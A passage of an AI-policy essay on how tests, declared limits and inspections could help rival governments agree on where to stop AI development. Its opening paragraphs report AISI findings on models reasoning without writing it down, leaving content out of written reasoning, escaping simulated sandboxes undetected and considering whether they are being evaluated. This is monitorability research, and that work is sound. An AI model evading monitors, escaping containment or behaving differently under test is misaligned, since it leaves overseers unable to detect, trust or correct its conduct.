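Tests are most useful if people can tell when a model misbehaves. AISI calls a model monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

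Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but this helps less if the model can do hard work without writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research into this ability, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers asked them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

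AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused the task in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

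In 96 percent of runs in another test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes it harder to rule out that the model behaved differently as a result, though it does not show that it did. 凤凰网科技 adds that AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but that AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

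These findings could bring two governments closer together by weakening their trust in tests. In the earlier example, a passed test left A 91 percent confident that people could control a system and B only 53 percent, because A thought an uncontrollable system would pass just 10 percent of the time. If AISI's results persuaded A that such a system would pass half the time, A's confidence after a pass would be 67 percent, and the gap between the two governments would shrink from 38 points to 14.

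B would still have little reason to become less cautious, however many tests the next system passed, because a model that stays inside a sandbox may only have recognised the test. Failures remain useful evidence, since a model that breaks out has shown that it can. If tests become less informative as models improve, evidence will probably close the gap mainly by lowering A's threshold, which requires A to be willing to learn that its earlier reassurance was weak.

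Evidence of an AI system's failure may also reveal its capabilities. For example, a full account of how an AI agent broke into a company's network would show both. In a close and decisive race, such evidence could make a rival more worried but also more determined to catch up.

### Where each side would draw the line

States can miss a stopping point because neither knows what the other would accept. In one version of the model, both would accept any level from 63 to 65. Suppose A claims that it could not go below 64.5, and B claims that it could not go above 63.5. Each has exaggerated by a step and a half in the hope of a better deal, and now no level appears acceptable to both. If both declared their true limits, they would see the overlap, but if those limits did not overlap, declaring them would only confirm that there was no deal.

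A declaration is cheap talk if a state loses nothing by making or breaking it. One way to judge a declaration is by how soon it would restrict the state that made it. If state A's best system is at 58, a promise to stop at 60 commits it to giving up gains almost immediately. The same promise from a state at 40 would require no sacrifice for years. A leading state's declared line is therefore stronger evidence of what it believes than a trailing state's, particularly if the leading state has already cancelled a training run or written the limit into law.

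Public promises can also constrain a government by making it politically damaging to break them. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters may care more about a promise to stop at a danger threshold, because breaking it would put them at risk too. But voters who had never believed in the danger would not mind, so a bold government's promise is probably easier to break than a cautious one's.

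Outsiders also have to be able to recognise the line. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 used an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The company and its reviewer could therefore disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though it had been declared.

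Even a single number was hard to measure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Two governments that had agreed to stop when AI doubled the speed of research could have disagreed about whether it had done so, even if both had read the private report.

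A workable declaration might therefore name something easier to observe than control or acceleration, such as a result on an agreed test or a quantity of computing power. But a computing limit is a poor measure of a system that uses better algorithms, and a developer can train a model to score just below a test limit. A bold rival may also treat a government's declared line as permission to go right up to it.

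### Whether each side is keeping the agreement

Even when the bargaining condition holds, a state may refuse a deal if it expects secret cheating. In the version where both states would accept a stop between 63 and 65, A's threshold is 75 and B's is 55. B expects to lose 16 if both stop at 63, and 20 in a conflict. If A secretly continued to 75, B would expect to lose 40. B should accept a stop at 63 only if it puts the chance of undetected cheating below about 17 percent. At 64 it can tolerate a chance of only about 9 percent, and at 65 none.

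Suppose B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A would start a secret project. Inspections would then have to catch at least 58 percent of such projects in time to stop them. If any inspections that caught more than half would expose A's algorithms, and A could not allow that, there would be no deal, even though both states preferred a stop at 63 to a conflict. Inspections might also discourage A from cheating, which would lower B's estimate of 40 percent and make weaker inspections acceptable.

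In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a state that its rival is complying, but not so much that it threatens the rival's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the states arm even though both would be better off under an agreement. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had given up its banned weapons could also have helped its enemies attack the regime. The other two are the great powers between the world wars and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The three cases together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

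Inspections of AI projects could make the inspected state less secure, because inspectors might learn how to build a better system or where a project is easiest to sabotage. The risk of sabotage matters more if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states would attack a rival's bid for superintelligence, because a government that opens its data centres to inspection also shows its rivals where to strike.

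Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that how bad the trade-off is depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely to detect a violation, and if the technology is deeply integrated, a close look exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI has both problems. The same data centre might train a medical model one month and a hacking system the next, and an inspector who examined its programs closely enough to tell the difference could also see the work of banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

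A limit based on computing power would ease the first problem, because an inspector could count chips or measure electricity without judging what the work was for. But it would miss projects that needed less computing power than expected. The trade-off is therefore probably milder for an agreement that bans only very large training runs than for one that bans a particular ability, such as automated AI research, which a laboratory can pursue on the same machines it uses for other work.

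Another way to ease the trade-off is to let an inspector see a lot but report only a little. Anthropic has tried something similar with METR. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced in October 2026 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace.

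METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's broadest conclusions about risk, which it could share freely, but leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but outside readers had to trust METR's judgement because they could not check it. Even with the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

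Both the American and Chinese governments would need to trust the inspector, so an organisation from either country would be a poor candidate to inspect the other's laboratories. A joint team would solve that problem but bring back the risk of spying, since each government would be admitting the other's experts. A compromise may be possible, such as a team from third countries, but it would have to resist pressure and theft by two of the world's strongest intelligence services.

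Proof that a rival has stopped would also not show what it might do with its existing lead. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, considers how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could send costly signals, or make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out. The proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and using hardware to keep systems from having certain abilities.

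Two things weaken such signals. First, the penalty for breaking a promise may outweigh the gain today but be trivial beside the gain later. Suppose a government would lose 10 in reputation by breaking a promise. That would deter it if it stood to gain 4, but not if it stood to gain 100 from a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong and then break it. Second, intentions change. A sincere government may lose an election or become more ambitious as its power grows, so even a perfectly honest signal is weak evidence of a future government's intentions.

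Patell and Guest are more hopeful when a rival is uncertain about the threat. In an invented example, a rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the United States will threaten its survival. It sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide the necessary advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get that advantage, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would use it. The total risk is 24 percent, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure to 50 percent, the total falls to 15 percent and the rival does not attack. If the rival were certain of the first two steps, the same promises would lower the risk from 80 to 50 percent, and it would still attack.

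Promises of restraint would therefore work best early, while the advantage is still in doubt. They also have to be verifiable. A rival that cannot examine an American AI system has only America's word that the system respects foreign sovereignty. AISI's findings suggest that even a rival that can examine the system may struggle to tell whether it is behaving well only because it is being tested.

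| Kind of disclosure | What it can fix | What it cannot fix | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mutual optimism about winning, which makes conflict look cheap | Disagreement about where the danger begins | States that learn they are level may cut corners on safety, and a state that learns it is behind may attack |
| Evidence of danger | A gap between thresholds that comes from different facts | A gap that comes from reading the same facts differently | The details may help a rival build the system, and reassuring results may mislead both sides |
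| Declared lines | Failure to find a stopping point that both would accept | A real lack of any such point | A rival may go right up to the line or use it to bargain harder |
| Compliance | Fear that a rival is cheating in secret | Doubt about what a rival will do with the lead it has, or after its leaders change | Inspections may expose algorithms, unrelated secrets and targets for sabotage |
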